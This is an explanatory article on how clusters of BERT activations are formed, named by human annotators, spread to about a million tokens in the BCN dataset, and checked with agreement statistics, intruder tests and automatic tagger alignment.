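# Naming clusters of neural-network activations: how concept labels are assigned, spread and checked

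## How activations are clustered and what a concept label is

Language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, turn each word of a sentence into a long list of numbers. To find out what the numbers stand for, researchers use a computer to sort the lists into groups, then read the words in some of the groups and name those groups, for example "ice hockey terms". They then attach the names to many more words, about a million in one dataset. Anyone who uses such a dataset has to trust each of these steps.

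In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) obtained two clusters of decimal numbers from BERT. One contains percentages, as in "9.6%" or "2.4 percent", and the other contains sums of money, as in "9.6 billion euros" or "2.4 million dollars". Part-of-speech tagging tags all of them as cardinal numbers, so a study that relied on those tags would miss the difference. The clustering procedure joins these two clusters to each other before it joins either to anything else. Dalvi and colleagues interpret this as a small hierarchy inside the model, with decimals at the top and their two uses underneath.

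### From a word to a vector

At each of its layers, BERT computes a vector of numbers for every token, meaning every occurrence of a word in a text. This vector is the token's activation, or representation, at that layer. BERT-base-cased, the version used in the 2022 study, has twelve layers above an initial embedding layer, and each vector holds 768 numbers. Because the layers mix in information from the surrounding words, the same word gets a different vector in each sentence. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) gives the example of "trump", which appears in several clusters that each capture a different aspect of the word.

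BERT also splits many rarer words into pieces and computes a vector for each piece. Dalvi and colleagues average these vectors to get one per word, which lets people judge whole words. For example, if a word has three pieces with the (much shortened) vectors (2, 0), (4, 2) and (0, 4), the word's vector is (2, 2). Averaging probably blurs some detail, since a pattern in a single piece, such as a suffix, counts for less.

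BERT's training consists largely of predicting hidden words from their context. Words that fit similar contexts call for similar predictions, which pushes their vectors together. Mikolov and colleagues in 2013 and Reif and colleagues in 2019 observed that word vectors group by grammar and meaning, and Dalvi and colleagues later hypothesized that such groups represent what a model has learned about language. The distance between two vectors adds up differences over all 768 numbers, so two tokens can be close because of topic, grammar, a capital letter or their place in the sentence, and the distance alone doesn't show which. The words in one entry in the dataset share four such properties: they start with a capital letter, come first in the sentence, are proper nouns and name people.

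### Merging by Ward's criterion

The 2022 study used agglomerative hierarchical clustering, which starts with every token in a cluster of its own and keeps merging two clusters at a time. Ward's criterion picks the pair. It chooses the merge that adds least to the total squared distance between the tokens and the mean of their cluster. For two clusters with m and n members, whose means lie a distance d apart, the added amount is

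(m × n) / (m + n) × d²

This example uses five invented tokens, each represented by two numbers. A (1, 1) and B (1, 2) are decimals in percentages, C (4, 1) and D (4, 3) are decimals in sums of money, and E (10, 2) is the word "Granny". Each cluster starts with one member, so the factor in front of d² is ½. The squared distance between A and B is 1, so merging them adds 0.5 to the total squared distance between tokens and their cluster means. This is the smallest increase for any pair, so A and B merge first, and their mean is (1, 1.5). Merging C and D would then add 2, while merging C with the new cluster would add about 6.2, so C and D merge and have the mean (4, 2). Merging the two pairs of decimals would then add 9.25, while merging "Granny" with the money pair would add 24.

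| Merge | Clusters joined | Added cost | Clusters left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | C and D | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | AB and CD | 9.25 | 2 |
| 4 | ABCD and E | 45.05 | 1 |

Percentages and money form separate clusters if the tree is cut into three, but they merge into a single cluster of decimals if it is cut into two. Both are correct readings of the same tree, but a person naming the clusters would write different labels in each case.

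In K-means, the researcher fixes the number of clusters, K, in advance. The algorithm places K centre points, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the centres stop moving. The result depends on where the centres start, so researchers usually run the algorithm several times and keep the best result. K-means tends to produce compact, roughly spherical clusters.

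Density-based methods look for dense regions of vectors separated by sparse ones. They don't require choosing K, and they can leave stray points unclustered. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) compresses the vectors with UMAP, clusters them with a density-based method called HDBSCAN, and treats the resulting labels only as "hypotheses for inspection". In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) chose not to compress their vectors because doing so may lose information.

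Researchers also have to choose a distance measure. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. It merges clusters by the average distance between their members and reports that no single distance measure suits all layers.

### How many clusters

Dalvi and colleagues set K to 1,000 to avoid having many clusters of more than 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five word types. They also tried two standard methods for choosing K, but found the results unreliable. The elbow method plots the spread within clusters against K to find the point beyond which adding clusters reduces the spread only slightly. The silhouette method compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. Sajjad and colleagues, a closely overlapping group, also found both methods unreliable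 and settled on 1,000.

Other studies used different numbers of clusters. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024; first circulated in 2023), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, used 600. They cite the BERT study as finding 600 to 1,000 clusters satisfactory, though that study's methods section gives only 1,000. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, used 350 for models trained on program code, after finding no clear elbow across the layers. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) used 400 for a baseline with Ward's criterion.

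If K is too small, unrelated concepts end up in the same cluster. If it is too large, related concepts are split up or clusters form from noise. This trade-off applies whatever is being clustered. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes it for short text tags rather than activations. That project started with 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 as poor.

Sajjad and colleagues report that their results do not depend much on K. Those results are the rates at which clusters match known linguistic categories in different layers and models. A rate can hold steady while individual clusters split and merge, as the decimals do in the small example, so the finding is little evidence that any particular label would stay the same if K changed.

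### Memory, and the words that had to go

Ward clustering, as these studies ran it, needs the distance between every pair of vectors. For 200,000 vectors, a full table has 40 billion entries and takes 320 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry, close to the roughly 400 gigabytes Dalvi and colleagues report. Doubling the number of tokens quadruples the memory. Dalvi and colleagues first drew 5 million tokens, which would have needed about 250 terabytes.

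The 5 million tokens came from 250,000 sentences picked at random from a 359-million-token collection of 2018 news. Removing words that occur only once, words with a frequency above ten, and closed-class words (such as articles, prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions) left about 210,000 tokens, or about 4% of the sample.

If that description is exact, the clustering covered only content words that occur two to ten times in 250,000 sentences. There would then be no clusters for pronouns, prepositions or common news words such as "government". Many names of people, places and teams would remain, which may partly explain why they are so common among the labels.

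This description may not be exact. The labels include months of the year, and month names seem unlikely to occur ten times or fewer in 5 million words of news. Sajjad and colleagues drew a sample of the same size from the same collection but did nearly the reverse, dropping words that occur *fewer* than ten times and keeping at most ten occurrences of each remaining word. Hawasly and colleagues liken the BERT study's filter to one that removes words occurring fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times. These three filters exclude different words, so it is unclear which words the dataset could never have labelled.

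| Study | Algorithm | Clusters per layer | Words left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | Agglomerative, Ward | 1,000 | Single occurrences, closed-class words, frequency above 10 |
| Sajjad and colleagues | Agglomerative, Ward | 1,000 | Frequency below 10; at most 10 occurrences kept per word |
| Hawasly and colleagues | Three compared | 600 | None in the full K-means runs |
| Sharma and colleagues | K-means | 350 | Frequency above 15,000, such as "int" and ";" |
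| *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery* | Agglomerative, Ward | 400 | Frequency below 5; at most 20 occurrences kept per word |

Hawasly and colleagues measured how filtering words by frequency affects the clusters. They clustered vectors from layer 20 of Llama-2-7B, a larger language model, once with all words and once without those that occur fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times. The filter halved the data. The share of clusters that matched a part of speech fell from 27.5% to 22.2%, and the share of parts of speech that at least one cluster matched fell from 55.6% to 28.9%. Part of the second drop may be nearly automatic, since the most frequent words in English are articles and prepositions, and a category that has lost most of its tokens is unlikely to fill a cluster. Whatever the cause, parts of speech that no cluster matches are also absent from the labels.

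### Cheaper algorithms

In that study, Hawasly and colleagues mainly wanted to find an algorithm that could handle the full data. They compared agglomerative clustering with K-means and with a hybrid that runs the Leaders algorithm first. Leaders passes over the data once, groups each vector with an earlier one within a set distance, and replaces each group with its mean. Agglomerative clustering is then applied to the means.

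There was no correct clustering to compare against, so the evaluation used versions of BERT with extra training on a tagging task, such as labeling parts of speech, and measured how well the clusters recovered the tags. A cluster counted as aligned if at least 95% of its words carried the same tag. The overall score is the average of the share of clusters that were aligned and the share of tags that at least one cluster matched, called coverage.

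On the same 245,000 vectors from the last layer, 60.2% of K-means clusters aligned with a part of speech, compared with 47.8% of agglomerative clusters, and coverage was 60% for both. On all 906,000 vectors, which were too many for agglomerative clustering, K-means reached 68.3% alignment and 75.5% coverage, while Leaders reached 62.0% and 71.1%. The methods differed most in memory use, with K-means needing under 14 gigabytes for the full set and agglomerative clustering needing 450 gigabytes for about a quarter of it. Leaders aligned better than K-means on a detailed grammatical tagging scheme in layers 10 and 11, and matched it on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model.

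The measure gives higher scores to clusters that reproduce linguists' existing categories, in models just trained on those categories. It does not show whether K-means also finds distinctions such as the one between percentages and money. Hawasly and colleagues acknowledge that their score may miss other aspects of quality.

A later comparison mostly favoured hierarchical clustering instead. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to rank clusters by how well they fitted a classifier's output. Hierarchical clusters got a better average rank than K-means clusters in seven of the nine settings with RoBERTa, Llama 2 and Qwen, though some of the gaps are small and each setting used 50 examples.

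Their own method learns a codebook of a few hundred reference vectors and assigns each token to the nearest one. It ranked first in eight of twelve settings, including those with BERT. It needed about 2.5 gigabytes of memory for 500,000 tokens, while K-means needed 17.5. Hierarchical clustering reached 229 gigabytes at 200,000 tokens and failed beyond that. Lower memory use is therefore a firm reason to choose K-means over Ward, but the two comparisons measured quality differently and got different results.

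The boundaries of a "concept" depend partly on the model and partly on the clustering algorithm. Dalvi and colleagues tried assigning new tokens to the cluster with the nearest mean, but gave up because their clusters had irregular shapes. K-means avoids this problem because it assigns every point to the cluster with the nearest mean.

### The label and the four stages behind it

Researchers use the word "concept" for several things. Dalvi and colleagues define it loosely as "a group of words that are meaningful", meaning that the words share some linguistic relation. They call a cluster uninterpretable when people can find no such relation. Sajjad and colleagues call every cluster an "encoded concept", whether or not it has a name. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) uses the word only for a description that people can understand. The concepts that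 a paper counts may therefore be clusters that nobody has looked at.

A concept label is the name someone gives to a cluster. In the BERT study, each label is a path from general to specific, such as "semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey", and a cluster can have several. For example, a cluster of German football players' first names that all appear at the start of a sentence has separate labels for German origin, football, first names and sentence position.

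The dataset that grew out of this work, BERT ConceptNet or BCN, went through four stages:

1. *Cluster.* The algorithm sorted about 210,000 tokens into 1,000 clusters, separately for each layer.
2. *Name some clusters.* Annotators judged 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer and produced 174 labels.
3. *Propagate.* A classifier assigned tokens from 2 million further sentences to the named clusters, and each token took over its cluster's labels. This gave 997,195 labelled tokens.
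4. *Use.* Researchers treat the labels as data, for example to look for the individual neurons in BERT that respond to one kind of name.

*ConceptX* (2022) implements the early stages in a web platform that shows annotators each cluster with its sentences and, where possible, an automatic linguistic label.

QCRI, the Qatar Computing Research Institute, calls BCN's annotation method "semi-supervised" on its project page, while in the paper Dalvi and colleagues call the approach to building the large dataset "weakly supervised". In supervised learning a program trains on examples with known correct labels, and in unsupervised learning, which includes clustering, it has no labels. Semi-supervised learning uses a small labelled set together with a large unlabelled one. Weakly supervised learning uses labels that are easy to get or come from an indirect source, some of which are expected to be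 wrong.

The paper's term fits BCN better. An algorithm assigned the classifier's training tokens to clusters, the new sentences were not used in training, and nobody read the million tokens one by one.

Tokens in such a dataset can get wrong labels in two ways. In a naming error, the cluster is coherent but its label doesn't describe what the members share, for example if someone labelled the cluster of percentages "sums of money". In an assignment error, the cluster's label is right but a token is in the wrong cluster, such as the "2.4" of "2.4 million dollars" among the percentages. A naming error spreads to every token later assigned to the cluster, and BCN has an average of 5,731 tokens per label. An assignment error affects one token, and a person looking at a cluster's most frequent words will seldom notice it. Some assignment errors are harmless because the wrong cluster has the same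 label as the right one.

BCN may contain a naming error. Dalvi and colleagues write that BERT separates land, sea and flying animals, but their list of labels includes only land animals and sea animals, and QCRI illustrates the label for land animals with birds. If a cluster of birds has that label, the label is wrong even though the grouping is fine.

Assignment errors are harder to define, because someone has to decide where a token belongs. One BERT cluster contains "Moms", "Granny", "Maid" and "Nanny". It also contains "housekeeping", from a sentence that praises welfare staff for uncovering an error in disability benefits and doesn't indicate anyone's sex. Dalvi and colleagues take this as a sign of bias that BERT picked up from its training data. For that purpose the token is correctly assigned, because its vector lies among those of the feminine roles, but a researcher using the cluster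 as a list of words for women would have to count it as an error.

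## Human annotators: how clusters are named and how far people agree

BCN's names come from 279 clusters, all in BERT's final layer. Dalvi and colleagues annotated only that layer because annotation is expensive, so BCN has no human names for clusters in BERT's earlier layers. Three annotators judged the clusters, and a consolidation step then settled any disagreements.

### The two questions

The annotators worked on the web platform that *ConceptX* describes. The platform shows each cluster as a word cloud, with more frequent words larger, alongside the source sentences and any automatic label. Annotators can look up unfamiliar words through a built-in Google search, which helps with clusters such as place names in Myanmar. Clusters in this study average about 210 tokens, so an annotator may name one after the few largest words in its cloud.

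Annotators first answered the question "Is the cluster meaningful?" with yes, no, or "don't know or can't judge". Under the instructions, a cluster is meaningful if its words are similar in meaning, syntax or form. The tutorial's example is a cluster of two-digit numbers named "semantic:number". Annotators who answered yes then had to pick a name from a list or add a new one. The list was empty at the start, and Dalvi and colleagues added finished labels to it for the next round.

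Dalvi and colleagues told the annotators to look first for a link in meaning, then for one in syntax, then for any other link. Since a cluster can have several labels, careful annotators could give different answers. For a cluster of German surnames, one annotator might record only that the words are German in origin, while another might add that they are last names, proper nouns and capitalized.

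For the second question, annotators saw the cluster next to its sibling, the cluster it pairs with in the tree, and judged whether the two would form a meaningful group. For example, a cluster of American rock bands and one of British rock bands combine into "rock bands". Annotators who answered yes also had to name the combined group. They answered this question only when the clustering algorithm had identified a sibling.

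*ConceptX* reports that six linguists annotated the clusters, while Dalvi and colleagues mention three annotators. Both can be true if three of the six judged each cluster. In that case, "annotator 1" in the published agreement figures may refer to different people for different clusters.

### What the annotators found

In the final answers, 243 clusters (87.1%) were meaningful and 36 were not. Because the sample was random, applying the same procedure to all 1,000 clusters would probably have given a figure between 84% and 90%. On the second question, 142 of 187 clusters (75.9%) formed a meaningful group with their sibling.

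The final counts include no "don't know" answers. The instructions recommend that answer when a group of words "is not understandable at all", a case that is hard to distinguish from a plain no. Any such answers must have been changed to yes or no during consolidation, or counted with the noes.

Of the 174 labels, 152 are semantic, 11 lexical, 10 morphological and one syntactic. The annotators were told to look for meaning first, so these counts don't by themselves show that BERT's last layer mostly groups words by meaning. If the annotators had been told to look for word form first, they would probably have given the same clusters more labels for suffixes and capital letters.

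The appendix gives a total of 183 labels, but its lists have 174 entries. Neither number is exact, since the dataset's statistics include labels missing from the lists, such as upper case and the suffix "-est". QCRI gives 219 unique concepts on its project page and describes the dataset as still growing.

The labels also vary in how specific they are. In the statistics, six separate entries have only the label "entertainment:sport", while others are as specific as ice hockey, rugby or "american_football:game_play". Four entries have the same pair of labels, adverb and the suffix "-ly". BERT's vectors put these words in different clusters, so the words presumably differ in some way that the labels don't show.

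### Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

To show that the annotators agreed, Dalvi and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Both correct for the fact that people who answer at random will sometimes give the same answer. Kappa is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. For each cluster, it is the share of pairs of annotators who gave the same answer, and these shares are then averaged over all clusters. If two of three annotators answer yes and one answers no, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the cluster contributes ⅓. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To get it, square each answer's share of all answers and add up the squares:

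Pₑ = p(yes)² + p(no)² + p(don't know)²

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch (1977), values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial".

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between two answers about the same cluster, and Dₑ is the average distance between two answers drawn at random from the whole pool. For yes/no answers, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't, and alpha nearly equals Fleiss' kappa. Alpha has the advantage of also allowing distances between 0 and 1, which matters for names because two names can partly match.

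| | First question: meaningful? | Second question: mergeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.917 | 0.821 |
| Kappa | 0.610 | 0.643 |
| Alpha | 0.610 | 0.638 |
| Chance agreement implied by kappa | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Chance agreement from the final counts | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The last two rows are not in the paper but follow from its figures. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives 1 − Pₑ = (1 − Pₒ) / (1 − κ). For the first question this is 0.083 / 0.390, or about 0.21, so chance agreement is about 0.79. The final counts give a similar value, 0.871² + 0.129² ≈ 0.78. Most of the 92% agreement is therefore expected by chance, because most answers are yes. Someone who always answered yes would match the final answer for 87% of the clusters.

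The same calculation gives a chance agreement of about 0.50 for the second question, as if yes and no were equally common. But 142 of 187 answers were yes, which gives 0.63. Kappa would then be about 0.51 with the same observed agreement, which is only "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale. For the third annotator alone, the published figures imply a chance agreement of 0.49, which is impossible with only two answers. A third answer must have entered the calculation, perhaps "don't know" or a blank, but nothing in the paper explains the gap.

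The number of clusters behind these figures is also unclear. One agreement rate for the first question is 0.915, which is impossible with 279 clusters because 255 matches give 0.914 and 256 give 0.918. The rates for the second question don't fit 187 clusters either. All of the published rates fit 177 clusters, so Dalvi and colleagues may have computed agreement on a subset.

### Agreement with what?

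Each published figure measures how closely one annotator agreed with the consolidated answer, and each figure in the table is the average of three published figures. The consolidated answer is based on the annotators' answers, so some agreement is guaranteed.

Suppose three people each toss a coin to label every cluster, and the majority decides. Each person would agree with the majority 75% of the time, because their own toss decides the majority whenever the other two differ. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.5, even though nobody has looked at the words.

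Dalvi and colleagues don't describe how the consolidation worked. If it was a majority vote on yes/no answers, we can calculate from their figures how far the annotators agreed with each other. The three annotators differed from the consolidated answer to the first question on 8.5%, 7.9% and 8.5% of clusters. At most one of three annotators can be outvoted on any cluster, so adding these rates shows that the annotators were split on about 25% of clusters. Only one of the three pairs of annotators agrees on each of those clusters, so average pairwise agreement is 1 − ⅔ × 0.25, or about 0.83. With chance agreement still at 0.79, kappa would be about 0.2, compared with the published 0.61.

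That is the least favourable case. If the consolidator sometimes overruled two or all three annotators, the annotators agreed with each other more than this. Also, when one answer dominates, a few disagreements can make kappa low because chance agreement is already high. The true figure could be anywhere from poor to respectable, and it should be computable from the raw annotations, which QCRI offers for download.

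There is still a good case for consolidating the annotators' answers. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 97% of the time. Discussion can do better than a vote when, for example, only one of the three recognizes the names of Brazilian football clubs. Statistical models can also estimate how reliable each annotator is and weight the answers accordingly. But the gain from combining answers depends on independent mistakes, and these annotators had the same instructions, word clouds and list of labels, so they may have made some of the same mistakes.

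### Agreement on names

The published kappas cover only the yes/no answers. If three annotators all found a cluster meaningful but named it "sport", "ice hockey" and "Canadian surnames", their agreement on whether it was meaningful would still be perfect. Dalvi and colleagues do not report how often annotators chose the same name, although BCN uses those names to label a million tokens.

Names are harder to compare than yes/no answers because they can be partly right. "Sport" and "sport:ice_hockey" don't match exactly, but neither is wrong for a cluster of hockey terms. Alpha can account for this by using a smaller distance for names that partly match. One simple way is to treat each name as a set containing the label and every label above it, so "sport:ice_hockey" becomes {sport, ice hockey}. The Jaccard distance between two sets is 1 minus the fraction of their combined labels that appear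 in both. "Sport" and "sport:ice_hockey" share one label out of two, so their distance is 0.5. The same rule works when a cluster has several labels.

In this invented example, two annotators name four clusters:

| Cluster | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Distance, exact match | Distance, sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sport | sport:ice_hockey | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | food | food | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | first name, title case | first name | 1 | 0.5 |
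| 4 | weather | sea | 1 | 1 |
| Average (Dₒ) | | | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Dₑ is the average distance over all 28 pairs that the eight answers can form. With exact matching, only the two "food" answers agree, so Dₑ is 27/28, or 0.96, and alpha is 1 − 0.75/0.96 ≈ 0.22. With sets, Dₑ is 26/28, or 0.93, and alpha is 1 − 0.50/0.93 ≈ 0.46, about twice as high for the same answers.

The result also depends on where the path starts. BCN's full labels, "semantic:entertainment:sport" and "semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey", share three of four levels, so their distance is only 0.25. An alpha for names therefore means little unless the researchers also report the distance they used.

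A distance of this kind needs a consistent hierarchy, but BCN's puts "origin:french" and "origin:europe:france" in separate branches. They share one label out of four, so their distance is 0.75, while "origin:europe:france" and "origin:europe:sweden" share two out of four and are 0.5 apart. By this measure, an annotator who wrote "french" for a cluster of French places would be further off than one who wrote "sweden". Someone would have to merge labels like "french" and "france" before calculating any distances.

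### The effect of the shared label list

The growing list of labels reduces these problems but also makes agreement harder to interpret. Three annotators who might otherwise write "ice hockey", "NHL" and "hockey teams" can all pick the same entry, so no one has to decide which of these mean the same thing. The dataset needs that consistency so that a researcher can find all the ice hockey tokens under one name.

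But people who choose from the same list will agree more often than people who write names on their own, even if they understand the cluster no better. Early choices also influence later ones, because once "entertainment:sport" is on the list, it's easier to select it for the next sports cluster than to work out what sets that cluster apart. This may be one reason why six entries stop at that level.

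The list may also explain why birds ended up under "land animal", the closer of its two animal labels, which also covers ants and bees. Automatic suggestions can similarly influence the choice of label. BCN's statistics include "WORDNET:noun.person" and "LIWC:funct", which contain the names of two existing word databases and may be suggestions that an annotator accepted unchanged.

Measuring this would take little extra work. Two annotators could name the same 50 clusters before seeing any list, then name them again with one. Some of the rise in agreement would come from common wording, which is useful in itself, so a third person would have to judge which of the free-form names mean the same thing.

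### Finding the word that doesn't belong

A more basic problem is that people are good at finding patterns, and almost any group of news words has something in common. A useful control would mix in random groups of words and count how often annotators call those meaningful, but Dalvi and colleagues report none. If annotators found a theme in half of the random groups, the 87% figure would be much less impressive.

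Topic-model researchers had the same difficulty earlier. A topic model sorts the vocabulary of a document collection into topics, each with a list of its most probable words, and people used to judge the topics by reading those lists. In 2009, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues replaced this with a task that has a right answer, described in *Reading Tea Leaves*. They took a topic's five most probable words, added an intruder and asked people to pick the word that didn't belong. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", nearly everyone picks "apple". If the five words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and are right one time in six.

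The intruder has a low probability in the topic being tested but a high one in some other topic, so that it doesn't stand out just by being rare. The score for a topic, called model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder:

model precision = number who pick the intruder / number who answer

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. Eight paid online workers did each set of ten tasks. The models that better predicted unseen text often had topics that people found less coherent.

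One of their topics shows why agreement between people isn't enough. The topic's own words included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", but seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder. A kappa for the workers would have been high for this item, while model precision was close to zero because nearly all of them disagreed with the model.

Chang and colleagues' second task resembles a check for assignment errors. People saw a document's title and opening along with four topics, three that the model had assigned to the document and one that it hadn't, and picked the topic that didn't fit. A version for BCN could show people a sentence with one word marked and ask which of four labels is wrong for that word.

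The original test would not work on BCN without changes. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns because early trials required too much encyclopedic knowledge, and they told people to ignore grammar and spelling. BCN is full of names of people, teams and places, and some of its clusters group words by a shared suffix or capital letter. People would need the source sentences and a way to look up names, and ConceptX already provides both.

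### Intruder tests on vectors and activations

Intruder tests later spread to word vectors. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), three annotators looked for the intruder among five words, four of which had the highest values on one dimension of the vectors. The study reports both accuracy and Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far the annotators agreed. *Word Equations* (2020) ran the task with and without the dimension's label as a hint. With the hint "ant", people had to find the odd one out among "beetle", "insect", "devote", "bee" and "ants". The hints improved accuracy (p = .040). This is modest evidence from one set of word vectors, but the comparison separates whether the words belong together from whether the label helps people see it, which BCN's annotation does not.

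Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, applied the test to the activations of a small language model. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. A judge saw five short passages, four of which activated the same feature, and had to pick the one that didn't, called the intruder. The tokens that activated the feature were highlighted in the four passages, and random tokens were highlighted in the intruder. Across 56 features, people were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

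Two people's scores on a smaller set of 40 features had a correlation of 0.87. This compares two people directly, unlike BCN's kappas, but each feature had only three to five trials. The judges were Paulo and Belrose, who know the method well, so other people might do worse.

They also varied how strongly the passages activated the feature, and human accuracy rose to 78% with the strongest tenth of activations. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found a similar pattern in image models with directions derived from K-means clusters, but it used measures of image similarity instead of human judges. Tests that use only the most typical members therefore make a group look more coherent than it is, and a word cloud dominated by frequent words may do the same.

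An intruder test, unlike a yes/no question, also lets researchers choose how strict to be. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies features of a model of protein structure, counts a feature as interpretable only if accuracy is at least 0.5, where chance is 0.20. If accuracy only had to beat chance at the usual 5% significance level, 61 of the 141 features tested would pass.

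The closest parallel to BCN is *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020), which tested clusters of images from two models trained without labels. Each model had 3,000 clusters, and one model's clusters came from running K-means on its vectors. Participants saw ten images from a cluster and chose which of two new images belonged to it, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

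When the wrong image was drawn at random from the rest of the collection, participants were right between 72% and 100% of the time, depending on the group of clusters. When it came from the most similar other cluster, accuracy fell to between 55% and 75%. Agreement among participants also fell, with Krippendorff's alpha as low as 0.07 in one group. People often could not tell what set a cluster apart from its nearest neighbour, even though they could see what it was about. Laina and colleagues suggest that 3,000 clusters may be too many.

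They then replaced the ten images with a short description written by a person. Accuracy was between 78% and 99%, usually a little lower than with example images and random alternatives. Occasionally the description worked better, as with "low quality photo", which is hard to guess from a few blurry pictures.

BCN's first question resembles the easy version of this test, since annotators judged each cluster without having to tell it apart from a similar one. For the second question, they saw siblings side by side but judged whether they could be combined, and answered yes for three quarters of them. Four entries are labelled as adverbs in "-ly", so in the harder version of the test, someone who had only the label could only guess which of the four a new adverb belongs to.

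## Labels borrowed from taggers, parsers and dictionaries

Software can automatically tag words with many of the categories linguists use, such as adverb, place name or past-tense verb, so researchers can label a cluster without anyone reading it. A program tags every token that went into the clustering and counts the tags in each cluster. A cluster whose tokens are nearly all adverbs gets the label "adverb". *ConceptX* uses this method, called alignment, so that people don't have to annotate familiar categories again. Dalvi and colleagues used it to compare BERT's layers because they had human labels only for the last one.

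### The rule and a worked cluster

Sharma and colleagues write the rule most clearly. A cluster C aligns with a category H if

|C ∩ H| / |C| ≥ θ

The top of the fraction counts the cluster's tokens that belong to the category, the bottom counts all the cluster's tokens, and θ is the threshold, usually 90%. Coverage looks at the same matches from the side of the categories:

coverage = categories with at least one aligned cluster / all categories

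Researchers need both numbers, because a thousand clusters of nouns would give perfect alignment and almost no coverage. Coverage is easy to satisfy, though, since one cluster of a dozen nouns covers "noun" even if thousands of other nouns are in mixed clusters. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage more strictly, as the share of a category's tokens that activate at least one of a chosen group of sparse autoencoder features.

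In an invented example, a cluster of 20 tokens contains "London" six times, "Paris" five times, "Berlin" four times, "Madrid" three times, and "French" and "German" once each.

| Category | Tokens | Share | Aligned at 90% | Aligned at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title case | 20 | 100% | yes | yes |
| Singular proper noun | 18 | 90% | yes | no |
| Political place, such as a city or country | 18 | 90% | yes | no |
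| First word of its sentence | 3 | 15% | no | no |
| Adjective | 2 | 10% | no | no |

The cluster has three labels at the 90% threshold and one at 95%. If the tagger mistags a single "Madrid" as an adjective, the share of proper nouns drops to 85% and the cluster loses the proper-noun label at 90% too.

The result also depends on whether the program counts tokens or unique words. Only four of the six unique words (67%) are proper nouns, so the cluster fails if each word counts once. Dalvi and colleagues describe their rule in terms of tokens, while Sajjad and colleagues define theirs on sets of unique words. The formula printed by Sajjad and colleagues also divides by the number of words in the category instead of the cluster, which would mean that a cluster matches "noun" only if it contains 90% of all nouns. Their examples make sense only if they divided by the size of the cluster, so this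 is probably a mistake in the notation.

### What matched in BERT

Dalvi and colleagues compared the 1,000 clusters from BERT's last layer with ten sets of categories. For four of these sets, they trained BERT-based taggers on text that people had tagged. For WordNet and LIWC, two databases that list words by category, they looked up each word. The remaining sets depend on a word's spelling or position.

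| Set of categories | What it records | Clusters matched |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Grammatical class, such as plural noun | 297 |
| Casing | Title case or upper case | 229 |
| Semantic tags | Type of meaning, such as person or month | 96 |
| CCG supertags | Which phrases a word combines with | 87 |
| Chunk tags | Whether a word begins or continues a phrase | 63 |
| WordNet | Broad senses, such as food or plant | 39 |
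| First word | Position at the start of a sentence | 35 |
| N-grams | A shared string of letters | 20 |
| LIWC | Psychological themes, such as religion | 15 |
| Suffix | A shared word ending | 5 |

The rows add up to 886, but some clusters are counted in more than one row, as in the example of the cities, and Dalvi and colleagues don't report how many clusters matched at least one category. Casing probably adds few clusters that aren't already in another row. Sajjad and colleagues found that more than 98% of the clusters that match casing contain named entities, so most of them should also match "proper noun".

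That makes the 96 semantic matches surprisingly few, because the semantic tags include persons, places and organizations. Some clusters may mix these types, for instance by grouping a football club with its players. The tagger may also make errors on rare names.

When Dalvi and colleagues merged the part-of-speech tags into nine coarse ones, the share of matched clusters rose from 30% to 50%. They conclude that BERT has learned coarser classes than the tagset distinguishes. A cluster that mixes singular and plural nouns, for example, matches only after the merge. But part of the rise is automatic, since merging tags can add matches and never removes any. If every word had the same tag, every cluster would match. A fairer test would be to merge the tags at random into nine groups of similar size and count the matches again, but Dalvi and colleagues don't report one.

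They sort the unmatched clusters into three kinds:

- *Mixtures of categories.* One cluster holds several forms of verbs, and another holds singular and plural nouns for foods and plants. No single fine tag reaches 90%, but a combination describes the cluster well.
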